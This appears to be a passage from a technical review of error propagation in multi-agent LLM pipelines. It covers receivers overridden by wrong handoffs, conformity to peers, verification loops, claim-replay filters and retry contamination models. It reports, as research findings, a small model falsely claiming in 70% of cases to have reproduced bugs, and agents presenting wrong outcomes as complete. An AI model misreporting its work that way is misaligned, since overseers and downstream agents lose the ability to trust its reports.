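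The rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so a stricter test altered only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. This edit overturned 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 correct answers on LBMusique and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, but only 1 of 33 on BIRD. Kimi's answers hardly changed on any of the three. A wrong conclusion alone can therefore be enough to cause an override, though the reasoning around it seems to contribute.

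Another possible explanation is that the model defers to a teammate. To test this, the researchers took 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve but the upstream model had got wrong, and varied how they introduced the same message.

| Presentation of the wrong message | Correct answers lost, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Message hidden | 1 |
| Draft from a teammate | 17 |
| Draft from an unverified tool | 16 |
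| No source given | 18 |
| Draft from a teammate, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 16 |

Neither the label nor the instruction made a detectable difference. DeepSeek and Kimi also showed no significant differences between labels, although Kimi lost so few answers that the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Having the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect it, so the order of reading can't be the main cause. The extra chance to change its answer can't be the main cause either, because in a control that gave both branches the same number of model calls, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers with the message and 2 without it. The paper's main text attributes these counts to BIRD. Its appendix describes a larger HotpotQA version in which, among questions that the upstream model got wrong, the receiver answered 34 correctly only when the message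 was hidden and 5 only when it was shown.

On HotpotQA, asking receivers to reason step by step cut the override rate for planted errors from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 15% to 1% for Kimi. It did not reliably reduce overrides by the upstream model's natural errors, and for GPT-5.4, an additional receiver, that rate rose from 15% to 32%. Planted errors may be easier to reject through reasoning than the mistakes models actually make. If so, a benchmark that uses only planted errors will make receivers look safer than they are.

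### Override rate and false accept rate

The 11.1% is not a false accept rate, because its denominator includes the many questions for which the upstream answer was right and there was nothing to reject. The difference is large for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, with evidence available:

| | Upstream wrong | Upstream right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 92 | 58 | 150 |
| Right without the message | 17 | 41 | 58 |
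| Right answers lost with the message | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Right answers gained with the message | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Right with the message | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Gong and colleagues report the first column and the totals, and the middle column follows by subtraction. The override rate is 12/58, or 21%. Among questions with a wrong message, the receiver had solved 17 alone and got 11 of those (65%) wrong with the message. This estimate comes from one receiver and a small sample, and its 95% interval is roughly 38% to 86%. A separate classification of the same 92 questions in the paper implies a rate closer to 56%. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 17 of 64, or 27%, so the rate also depends heavily on the task.

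Even the 65% leaves out most of the faulty drafts, because GPT-4o-mini couldn't solve 75 of the 92 questions anyway. The paper's classification includes those drafts, and it shows GPT-4o-mini following the upstream error in 93% of cases on BIRD, 71% on LBMusique, 61% on HotpotQA and 95% on DROP, which had only 22 wrong drafts. These figures match the definition of a false accept rate most closely. The BIRD figure may be too high, because the classification counts every wrong final query as "follows", and some of those queries may contain the receiver's own mistakes.

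The 21%, 65% and 93% figures all come from one receiver on one benchmark. The 65% is the best guide to how often a wrong message overrides a correct answer, while the 93% shows how rarely the receiver stopped a fault. To stop more faults, the receiver would often have had to abstain, reroute or take some other recovery action instead of answering, but the prompts asked only for a final answer.

### Help and harm that cancel

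In the BIRD table, the message changed whether 26 of 150 answers were right. It made 14 wrong answers right and 12 right answers wrong, so final accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Someone comparing only final accuracy with and without the message would conclude that the handoff does almost nothing. The invented two-receiver example showed the same problem with accuracy, and the BIRD table shows it in real data.

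Averaged over all 25 combinations with evidence, the message value was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3. This average is near zero partly because gains in some combinations offset losses in others, so it is poor evidence that a particular handoff is harmless. The value was +21.8 for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA and −12.7 for GLM-5 on BIRD. Kimi, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, which generally solved more questions alone than GPT-4o-mini did, were receiving drafts from a weaker model, and the message lowered their accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations. When Gong and colleagues put GPT-5.4, Kimi or Qwen-Plus upstream and kept GPT-4o-mini as the receiver, the value was positive in all six combinations they tried.

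### When removing a suspect message pays

A designer could add a detector that removes messages it suspects of being wrong. Whether this helps depends on its precision *p*, the share of removed messages that really were wrong. Let *b* be the accuracy gained by removing a wrong message and *c* the accuracy lost by removing a right one. The expected change per removed message is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

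which is zero when

*p* = *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Below this break-even precision, the filter does more harm than good. On BIRD, removing wrong messages gained 10.9 points and removing right ones lost 20.7, so the break-even precision is 20.7/(20.7 + 10.9), or 66%. The 10.9 points are a net gain of ten questions, one fewer than the item-level table implies. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the break-even precision is 25.4/(25.4 + 1.7), or 94%. The paper gives only these two, but its other figures imply a loss of 18.9 points from removing right messages on LBMusique and a break-even precision of 74%.

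| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing a wrong message | 10.9 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Loss from removing a right message | 20.7 points | 18.9 points | 25.4 points |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Share of all messages that were wrong | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Precision of the detector tested | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Accuracy before and after filtering | 40.0% → 46.0% | 53.9% → 55.3% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

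Removing every message is equivalent to using a filter whose precision equals the share of messages that were wrong. That share is below the break-even precision on all three benchmarks, and removing every message lowered accuracy on all three. The detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had precision above break-even on BIRD and LBMusique but far below it on 2WikiMultihopQA. In every case, accuracy changed in the direction the formula predicts, though the changes are small for samples of 120 to 160 questions, and only 16 of the 2WikiMultihopQA messages were wrong.

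The formula assumes that the removed messages are typical. A detector that catches only blatant mistakes might remove messages the receiver would have rejected anyway, which would make the gain smaller than *b*. A filter's precision also falls as wrong messages become rarer, so a better upstream model can make a useful filter harmful, as with receiver B earlier.

Removing the message is also a crude way to use a detector's output. Gong and colleagues tried adding a warning to the message instead. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little, and one that identified the actual conflict with the evidence helped most. A warning about a made-up conflict did not help. The useful warnings relied on the answer key, so they indicate how much a good diagnosis could help, but a real detector would have to produce that diagnosis without the key.

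### Wrong messages that help

The break-even formula also assumes that removing a wrong message helps, which was not the case with Kimi as the upstream model on LBMusique. Kimi answered 87 questions incorrectly, yet its messages raised the receiver's accuracy on those questions by an average of 10.5 points. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, as the override results would suggest, but rose by 19.1 points on the 69 it couldn't. In most cases where a wrong message helped, Kimi's reasoning contained the right answer even though its conclusion was different. Here *b* is negative, so even a detector with perfect precision would lower accuracy by removing the messages it flagged.

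Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied such messages in *Wrong but Useful*. Five copies of a model each wrote a solution to a science or mathematics problem, and another copy, the integrator, read all five and produced a final answer. The researchers saved the messages and reran the integrator with and without each one. They define a message's trajectory value as the change it makes in the integrator's chance of being right. This is the message value from above, applied to a single message in a fixed group.

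In one problem about rolling metal, all five proposed answers were wrong. One message included a formula that gives the correct answer, 7.00 mm, but gave 1.73 mm as its final answer. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs with that message and in none of 20 without it. Removing a different wrong message from the group raised the integrator's success to 19 of 20 runs. Grading against an answer key would mark both messages as faulty, although one helped the integrator and the other badly misled it.

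Messages with wrong answers do sometimes help, but this may not be common. For Google's Gemma model, Yang and colleagues picked 73 such messages that had seemed to help and retested each with 20 fresh runs. The benefit held up for 34, while chance would explain at most 11 to 21, depending on how it is estimated. The result no longer passed their strictest test when SciBench, one of the five benchmarks, was excluded, and the evidence for the open model gpt-oss-120b was weak. They also had the senders state an answer before reasoning, which increased the number of wrong answers attached to partly sound work.

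Two messages with different mistakes can also lead the receiver to the right answer together when neither does so alone, as in a school-level mathematics example from *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026).

This complicates the label "faulty artifact" for messages that contain reasoning. A receiver that rejects the conclusion but keeps the formula has handled the handoff well, but a benchmark that recorded only "accept" or "challenge" could not capture this. A benchmark could instead label messages by their effect on the receiver. *SafeRoute-MAS* (2026) describes a filter that estimates, for each message, the probability that removing it would correct a wrong final answer and the probability that removing it would make a correct one wrong. It weights the second outcome twice as heavily as the first, and its main measure of risk is the share of removals that took away a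 helpful message. Such estimates are hard to make in advance. None of the lightweight selectors that Yang and colleagues tested reliably identified useful errors, and a trained selector did no better on new questions than removing messages at random.

### Pressure from several peers

Related research on conformity measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when its peers assert a wrong one. These studies usually script the answers of imaginary peers instead of using a real upstream model. Because every message in the denominator is wrong, their rates can be compared with the 65% and 27% above but not with the 11.1%.

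*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. The first row below, with a single peer, is closest to a handoff.

| Correct answers switched to the peers' wrong answer | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate science) | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
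| Four wrong peers who agree | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

When models abandoned an answer after four peers agreed on another, they switched to the peers' answer 84–89% of the time, close to the 94% in Gong and colleagues' audit. Models deferred to peers most on questions they had little means of checking themselves. Model size made no clear difference.

Hussain and Nielbo also measured receptivity, the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers are right. Every prompt that made models more likely to keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections, except that step-by-step reasoning improved both rates on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On MMLU, a published method that tells the model to reflect first raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. In handoffs, a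 prompt urging the receiver to be more sceptical may therefore lower the false accept rate only by raising the false alarm rate. Lowering both rates requires new information, such as a derivation or a lookup.

Peers may also mislead a model more easily than they correct it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small models six scripted peers. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They fixed 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided, but only 51.5% when the peers were unanimously correct. Part of the gap may come from difficulty, since questions that a model got wrong at first are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, which would limit their ability to correct a model. Results varied widely by model, with unanimous wrong peers overturning 18% of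 Gemma's correct answers and 96% of Qwen's.

Much of the conformity effect remains when the wrong answer isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, inserted a wrong answer six times with no source, and six small models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%, but labels such as "Person 1" didn't raise it. This fits the finding that the labels "teammate" and "unverified tool" made no difference. Identity can matter in other settings, however. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more to wrong answers from a group they belong to and less to those from an outside group.

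### Imperfect evidence and longer chains

Gong and colleagues gave their receivers better evidence than most real pipelines supply: either the passages known to contain the answer or the full description of the database. With incomplete search results, a receiver would answer fewer questions correctly alone, so a wrong message would have fewer correct answers to override. But the receiver would also have less evidence for rejecting a wrong message. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

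All five benchmarks have short or checkable answers, so the rates may not carry over to plans or reports. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of an override in tool use. A receiver working alone correctly chose to call a weather tool, but when a message directed it to look for the result in stored messages, it did that instead. A single trace does not show how often this happens.

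The experiment also covers only one handoff. In a longer chain, later receivers may pass an error on or move back towards their own reading of the evidence. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) examined 576 handoffs in which agents passed on a numerical stance, a level of confidence and a reason. In 366 of them, the incoming stance differed from what the receiver would have concluded from the evidence alone. The receiver changed the stance in 42% of those cases, and on average moved it 24% of the way to its own judgment. Receivers built on a different model from the sender reproduced the incoming stance 53% of the time, compared with 76% for receivers built on the same model. Removing the reasons from the messages cut the drift along the chain by more than three-quarters, while removing the numbers instead cut it by about a third.

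## What a checking step catches and what it breaks

Gong and colleagues' receivers had to judge a message and answer the question in the same step. A pipeline can instead use a separate step to inspect each artifact and trigger a correction if something looks wrong. That step can stop errors from spreading, but it can also interrupt or damage sound work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, set out to measure both effects in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells Leni, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

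### Execute, observe, compare, correct

Leni's verification loop has four stages. A model performs an action (execute). The system inspects the result by a different route from the one that produced it (observe) and checks what it finds against the original instruction (compare). If the two don't match, the model makes a targeted fix and the system observes again (correct). If they match, the result moves on.

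The separate route matters for spreadsheets because a wrong value can go unnoticed during editing. Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose model, edits the workbook through a software library that can write formulas but can't calculate them. The server then recalculates every formula in LibreOffice, a free office program, and reads the values back through separate code. Leni-Cell-S, a small model the company trained for this job, compares those values with the task and flags discrepancies. Opus attempts a repair after each flag, and the loop runs at most twice.

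Dastidar describes such a loop with four rates, which map onto the terms already introduced.

| Rate | Meaning | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | Share of faulty steps that the checker flags | Recovery recall, or 1 − false accept rate |
| Fix rate *r* | Share of flagged faults that end up repaired | Repair rate divided by recovery recall |
| False alarm rate *f* | Share of sound steps that the checker flags | The same |
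| Breakage rate *b* | Share of false alarms that damage a sound step | The same |

In the formula for the two receivers, *r* and *f* had different meanings. There, *r* was the repair rate and *f* was the share of artifacts that arrive faulty. In Dastidar's notation, the repair rate is the product *cr*.

Let *p* be the probability that a step is right before the check. A right step stays right unless a false alarm damages it, and a wrong one becomes right only if the checker catches it and the fix works. The two-receiver formula, rewritten to count right steps instead of faulty ones, therefore becomes

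*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

Subtracting *p* leaves (1 − *p*)*cr* − *pfb*, so the loop helps only if

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*.

The left side is the share of steps the loop repairs, and the right side is the share it breaks. Raising *p* shrinks the left side and enlarges the right, so a better upstream model could turn receiver B from useful to harmful.

### What Leni's checker caught

Dastidar measured the loop on 400 spreadsheet tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, where a single wrong cell in the graded region fails the task. The loop ran on 397 of them.

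| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker passed it** | 357 | 32 |
| **Checker flagged it** | 0 | 8 (6 repaired, 2 not) |

The catch rate *c* is 8/40, or 0.20, so the false accept rate is 80%. With only 40 faulty workbooks, the 95% interval for *c* runs from about 10% to 35%. The fix rate is 6/8, or 0.75, with an interval from about 41% to 93%. The false alarm rate is 0/357, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The breakage rate can't be estimated because there were no false alarms.

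The six rescued tasks account for 1.5 percentage points of the final score of 91.25%. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25% on the public leaderboard, in a separate run with a minimal prompt. Dastidar attributes the other 9.5 points of the 11-point difference to prompting and the software around the model. Catching all 32 missed errors would add 8 points if every repair worked, or 6 points at the measured fix rate.

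The paper also reports that on 26 tasks the agent changed its workbook during the first pass and entered a second, and that 22 of those tasks ended up right. This is hard to reconcile with these counts. The checker flagged only eight workbooks, so at least 18 changed without a recorded flag. If some of those were wrong before the change, the loop repaired more than six. Any that were already right were reworked needlessly, which is close to a false alarm even if no harm followed. The flag counts may therefore understate both *c* and *f*.

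We can illustrate the effect of such rates on a chain of ten steps that are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, as in the compounding formula.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Loop with *c* = 0.20, *r* = 0.75, *f* = 0 | 0.9575 | 0.65 |
| Same loop with *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2 | 0.948 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the loop repairs 0.75% of all steps and breaks 0.95%, so it does slightly more harm than good. At that breakage rate, the loop would help only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 3.9%. The example is only an illustration. The 5% and 20% are invented, and Dastidar measured *c* once per task, on finished workbooks, so a checker might catch more or fewer errors in the middle of a chain.

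Dastidar predicts that the loop's benefit grows with the length of the chain. Under the formula, the ratio between the success rates with and without the loop does grow, but the gain in percentage points peaks at about 6 points around step 21 and then shrinks, because very long chains mostly fail either way. In Leni's results on GAIA, which has longer tasks, the loop seemed to add about one point, but the comparison figure was an internal estimate, so the results can't settle whether the prediction holds.

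### Who does the checking

When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the small checker and checked its own workbooks, with the rest of the loop unchanged, rescues fell from six to two. Dastidar concludes that the loop's value comes from the checker being both independent and specialized. The evidence is thin because it comes from single internal runs and a difference of four tasks. The swap also changed two things at once, since Opus was neither independent of the work nor specially trained to check it. Testing a general model from another company could separate the two explanations, but Leni hasn't done this. The small checker wasn't fully independent either, because its training included explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6.

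*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on independence. In the study, 37 open models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged their own and one another's answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. When the checker and solver were different models, the checker also accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions resembled the solver's in wording and content.

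Lu and colleagues compare pairs of solver and checker by verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. It approximates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Before Leni's checker ran, 357 of 397 workbooks were right (89.9%). Of the 389 that passed, 357 were right (91.8%), so the verifier gain was just under two points.

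Besides bias towards familiar answers, self-checking may add little because some models have already checked their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains also depended on the task, and were larger for Sudoku and mathematics, where checking can be much easier than solving, than for factual recall, where checking takes much the same knowledge as answering.

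Self-checking catches more when an agent can test its work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work through the command line. Language models located the point at which each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. This gave them an independent grade for the work that the agent then checked.

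The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. On average, they caught 61% of the wrong solutions, repaired 49% of those they caught, and passed 90% of the right solutions. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one. The catch rate is three times Leni's, but these agents' mistakes may have been easier to expose, so the difference doesn't show that they are better checkers.

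Luo and colleagues also found that a model learns checking better from mistakes like its own. They had a stronger model take over solutions begun by a small one, then trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. The small model then solved 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.2% when the stronger model had also produced the initial solutions.

### Replaying a claim before the handoff

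When a claim in a handoff describes an action, a pipeline can test the claim by repeating the action. *Scrouting* (Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a system that fixes bugs. A small model, SuperScout-7B, explores the code and writes roughly a page of notes listing the relevant files, its dead ends and usually a command that is supposed to reproduce the bug. A more capable model receives the notes and writes the fix.

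Before the handoff, the system runs the command on the unrepaired code in an isolated sandbox, where a mistake can do no harm. The command should fail, because the bug is still there. If it runs without error, it hasn't reproduced the bug, so the system deletes the claim and its test file and passes on the rest of the notes. A command can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reported bug, so a failure doesn't fully prove the claim.

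The researchers applied the test to handoffs for 266 Python tasks. Of these, 249 claimed to have reproduced the bug.

| Result of the replay | Claims | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed as claimed, so the claim was genuine | 50 | 20% |
| Ran without error, so the claim was false | 174 | 70% |
| Inconclusive, for example because a file was missing | 25 | 10% |

The system's stated rule would also delete the inconclusive claims, but the paper counts only the 174 as stripped. Claims were least reliable when the small model had used up its turns and the system still required notes. Only 9% of those claims were genuine, compared with 22% of the rest.

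The replay shows how many false claims the fixing models would have received, but not how many they would have accepted. Mukunda NS and colleagues didn't test the models on unfiltered notes, so nobody knows how many more bugs were fixed because of the filter. In an earlier trial with 99 tasks, apparently run before the filter existed, the notes raised the success rate of one fixing model, Kimi K2.5, by 4.0 points, compared with 3.8 points on the main benchmark with the filter in place. The tasks differed and neither gain was statistically significant, but the figures give no sign that the filter had a large effect.

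### How the share of faulty inputs changes the cost

Seven in ten of SuperScout's claims were false, whereas one in ten of Leni's workbooks was wrong when it reached the checker. A checker with the same false accept rate on both would let through seven times as many faults per item checked from SuperScout as from Leni. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of faulty artifacts and challenges 5% of sound ones. These are its results for 1,000 artifacts, depending on how many arrive faulty.

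| | 2% faulty | 10% faulty | 70% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty artifacts accepted | 4 | 20 | 140 |
| Sound artifacts challenged | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| Share of accepted artifacts that are faulty | 0.4% | 2.3% | 33% |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 25% | 64% | 97% |

The checker's rates are the same in every column; only the share of faulty handoffs changes. When 2% are faulty, a receiver can rely on almost everything that passes, but three in four challenges are false alarms. When 70% are faulty, nearly every challenge is justified, but a third of what passes is wrong.

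The command-line agents were near the right-hand side of this table. Their checks caught a much larger share of errors than Leni's checker did, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were right, compared with 92% for Leni's checker. The two measures therefore rank the checkers in opposite orders. The average rates that Luo and colleagues report imply that only about three in ten of the agents' first solutions were right, against nine in ten of Leni's workbooks.

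When few citations are fabricated, most of a citation checker's flags can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references, assumes that about 2% of citations in real submissions are fabricated. At that rate, one flag in six from the best language-model checker is correct, and one in 39 from the worst. Giving a checker database lookups raised its catch rate to 97–99%, compared with 82% for a cautious rule-based checker. But the checker with lookups tended to flag a citation as soon as any one database had no match, and its false alarm rate was 43–48%, compared with 5% for the rule-based checker. If 2% of citations are fabricated, about one in 24 flags from the checker with lookups is correct, and about one in four from the rule-based checker.

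Some published error rates for checks depend on the share of faulty inputs because they are divided by all inputs. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tests a final check on agents' retail tasks. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones (17%). It failed to reject 54 wrong outcomes, so its false accept rate is 54/137, or 39%. The paper instead reports a "false-pass rate" of 21%, which is the 48 wrong outcomes that the agent had presented as complete divided by all 229 outcomes. That rate would fall if the agent made fewer mistakes, even if the check stayed the same. Rejecting a wrong outcome also doesn't complete the task, and the underlying success rate was 40% with the check and 38% without it.

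A false accept rate of zero isn't enough either, because the check can still reject sound results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a check on search results in a simulation that corrupts a set share of them. The check draws two results for the same query and accepts only if at least half of their combined words appear in both. Otherwise it tells the agent there were no results. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the check accepted no corrupted results, but it accepted only 51% of all results when 30% were corrupt, 23% when half were, and 8% when 70% were. Those figures are close to the chance that both draws are clean (49%, 25% and 9%), which suggests that the check discarded roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of the sound results. The check raised Qwen's answer scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered those of a Llama model by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

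### Contract checks

Maat, the rule-based checker that Elina tested, uses a contract that records facts and limits every agent in a workflow must respect, such as the largest permitted discount or the identity of a policyholder. In one insurance workflow, an agent set a payout of €1,310 where the contract required €810, and Maat stopped the handoff before it reached the payment agent. Maat validates handoffs without a language model, so the same handoff and configuration always give the same verdict.

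This predictability comes with limited coverage, because a false statement passes if no rule forbids it. Even when a rule exists, it may not stop the error. An e-commerce agent repeatedly counted revenue twice, and Maat, in the first version of the study, only logged a warning.

Elina's review of the 94 halts shows how else a contract can fail. Maat stopped the planted defect in 45 cases and a genuine defect that nobody had planted in another 13. One halt was a justified request for help. The 35 false alarms mentioned earlier all came from faults in the rules or the checker's software:

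| Cause of the false alarm | Halts |
|---|---|
| State left over from earlier trials made Maat demand source information, which it then failed to recognize | 22 |
| Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing work | 8 |
| Maat compared a correct refusal to pay with the amount due on an approved claim | 4 |
| Maat read transaction counts as tax rates | 1 |

False alarms accounted for 17 of the 22 halts in the hospital workflow but none of the five in a business-process workflow. A deterministic checker repeats such mistakes whenever the same conditions recur, although that also makes them easier to trace and fix. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but hasn't yet reported new live runs. Maat was also tested by its own developer, and every agent in the study used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

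Rules are most reliable when they test something a computer can establish exactly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands before they ran. Checks for valid syntax and for whether the named program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. A further check, on whether the program supports the options in the command, raised the catch rate to 95.8% and the false alarm rate to 10.0%. That check relies on the programs' help texts, which are sometimes incomplete. Letting the checker abstain when it was unsure reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% and kept the catch rate at about 96%.

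A contract can also test the wrong condition. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied simulated household robots that perform one skill after another. At first, a move counted as complete when the robot reached the target's area, even if the object was too far away to grasp. The researchers then required the object to be within arm's reach. With the same robots and tasks, the stricter check exposed 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next skill and led to 25 more attempts to move. The robots completed one of ten tasks, up from none. Human reviewers agreed with 20 of 21 sampled rejections, but this doesn't show how many bad handoffs the checker accepted.

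## Whether trying again works

When a checker flags a fault, the simplest repair is to run the step again. Retry success measures how often this works. A low figure can mean that the failed attempt made the next one more likely to fail, or only that the retried tasks were the hard ones.

### The independent-retry baseline

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

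1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compared this formula with published results for three coding agents: Verdent (a commercial product), USEagent (a research system) and OpenHands (an open-source project).

| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved in several attempts | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% in three | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% in five | 86.7% |
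| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% in five | 79.0% |

The formula greatly overestimates success for all three. Even the observed figures overstate how well a real pipeline would do, because they count a task as solved if any attempt passes the official tests. A pipeline without those tests would also have to work out which attempt to keep.

### The contamination model

Yang explains the Verdent result by what stays in the model's context, the text it can read while working. If a failed attempt remains there, its wrong outputs and mistaken reasoning may mislead the next attempt. Yang calls this contamination and models a task as a chain of *T* steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ after any failed attempt. A whole attempt therefore succeeds with probability

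*p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ at first, and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ on every retry.

All *K* attempts fail only if the first fails and then the other *K* − 1 do, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

For Verdent, *p*₀ is 0.761 and the three-attempt result is 0.812. The first attempt leaves 0.239 of the tasks unsolved, and after two retries 0.188 remain. Hence

(1 − *p*₁)² = 0.188/0.239 = 0.787,

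which gives *p*₁ = 0.113. In this model, an attempt succeeds 76% of the time in a clean context and 11% of the time in a contaminated one. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculates that contamination makes each step about seven times as likely to fail.

The 11% figure is a good description of how often retries succeed. Of every 1,000 tasks, 239 fail at first and 51 of those are solved within two retries. The 239 tasks take between 427 and 478 retries in total, depending on which retry solves the 51, so between 10.7% and 11.9% of retries succeed, whatever the cause. The factor of seven is less certain because it depends on the assumed number of steps. With one step, it would be 3.7.

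### Why the close fit is no evidence

Yang reports that the model fits the Verdent data with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Yang solved for *p*₁ using the same 0.812 that the model then reproduces. A real test would need a result that was not used to set *p*₁, such as the success rate after five attempts.

The same calculation also indicates "contamination" where there can be none. According to Yang, USEagent and OpenHands started each attempt with no failed attempt in context. Solving the formula for their results still gives a *p*₁ of about 0.07 for both, down from first-attempt rates of 0.33 and 0.27. Yang attributes their shortfall to correlated difficulty, meaning that an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, and says the model doesn't cover this. The Verdent figures don't rule out the same explanation.

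In fact, difficulty alone can reproduce the contamination formula exactly. Suppose Verdent always solves 73% of tasks and has an 11.3% chance on each attempt at the other 27%, with nothing carried over between attempts. Its first-attempt success is then

0.7305 + 0.2695 × 0.113 = 0.761.

Only tasks in the hard group fail, so each retry has an 11.3% chance of success. This gives the same predicted success rates as the contamination model for any number of attempts. A split like this exists whenever *p*₁ is below *p*₀, with a hard group of size (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁), so measuring the success rate at each number of attempts can't distinguish the two explanations.

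Clearing the context before a retry helps if the failed attempt itself raised the error rate, but gains nothing if retries fail only because the tasks are hard. Yang calculates that clearing it would let Verdent solve 21% more tasks within three attempts. This assumes that a fresh attempt at a task the agent has just failed succeeds 76% of the time, as if the task were drawn at random. Yang's theorem that clean restarts always do better also depends on an assumption, the model's premise that a failed attempt raises the error rate.

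Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't specify what the agent retained, so the failed attempts may not have stayed in context. Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in the tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An OpenAI audit found defects in at least 16% of them, and if a faulty test rejects correct solutions, no retry can pass it.

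The fresh-restart figures also have limits. *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), the source of the results for USEagent and OpenHands, measured one attempt on 1,271 tasks but five attempts on only a random sample of 295. The tasks also come from five datasets of very different difficulty, with USEagent's first-attempt success ranging from 6.0% to 45.6%. Applying the independence formula to each dataset separately and averaging the results lowers the prediction for five attempts from 87% to 78%. Differences between the datasets thus explain about a quarter of the gap, and most of it arises within them. On the dataset drawn from SWE-bench Verified, for example, the formula predicts 95% and USEagent reached 67%. USEagent's model also ran at a temperature of zero, which minimizes random variation in its output, so some of its five attempts may have been nearly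 identical.

### Continued and fresh context on the same failures

To separate the causes, an experimenter would collect tasks that failed on the first attempt and retry each one in two ways, once with the failed attempt still in context and once without it. The files, the feedback and the number of attempts would have to be the same in both. Write *r_c* for retry success with the continued context and *r_f* for retry success with a fresh one. The drop from first-attempt success then splits into two parts:

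*p*₀ − *r_c* = (*p*₀ − *r_f*) + (*r_f* − *r_c*).

The first bracket is the effect of difficulty, because the retried tasks are a harder set, and the second is the effect of contamination from the old context. For Verdent, the total drop is 64.8 points. If fresh retries succeeded on 20% of the failed tasks, difficulty would account for 56.1 points and contamination for 8.7. In Yang's model, all 64.8 points come from contamination. No published experiment seems to make exactly this comparison, but several make similar ones.

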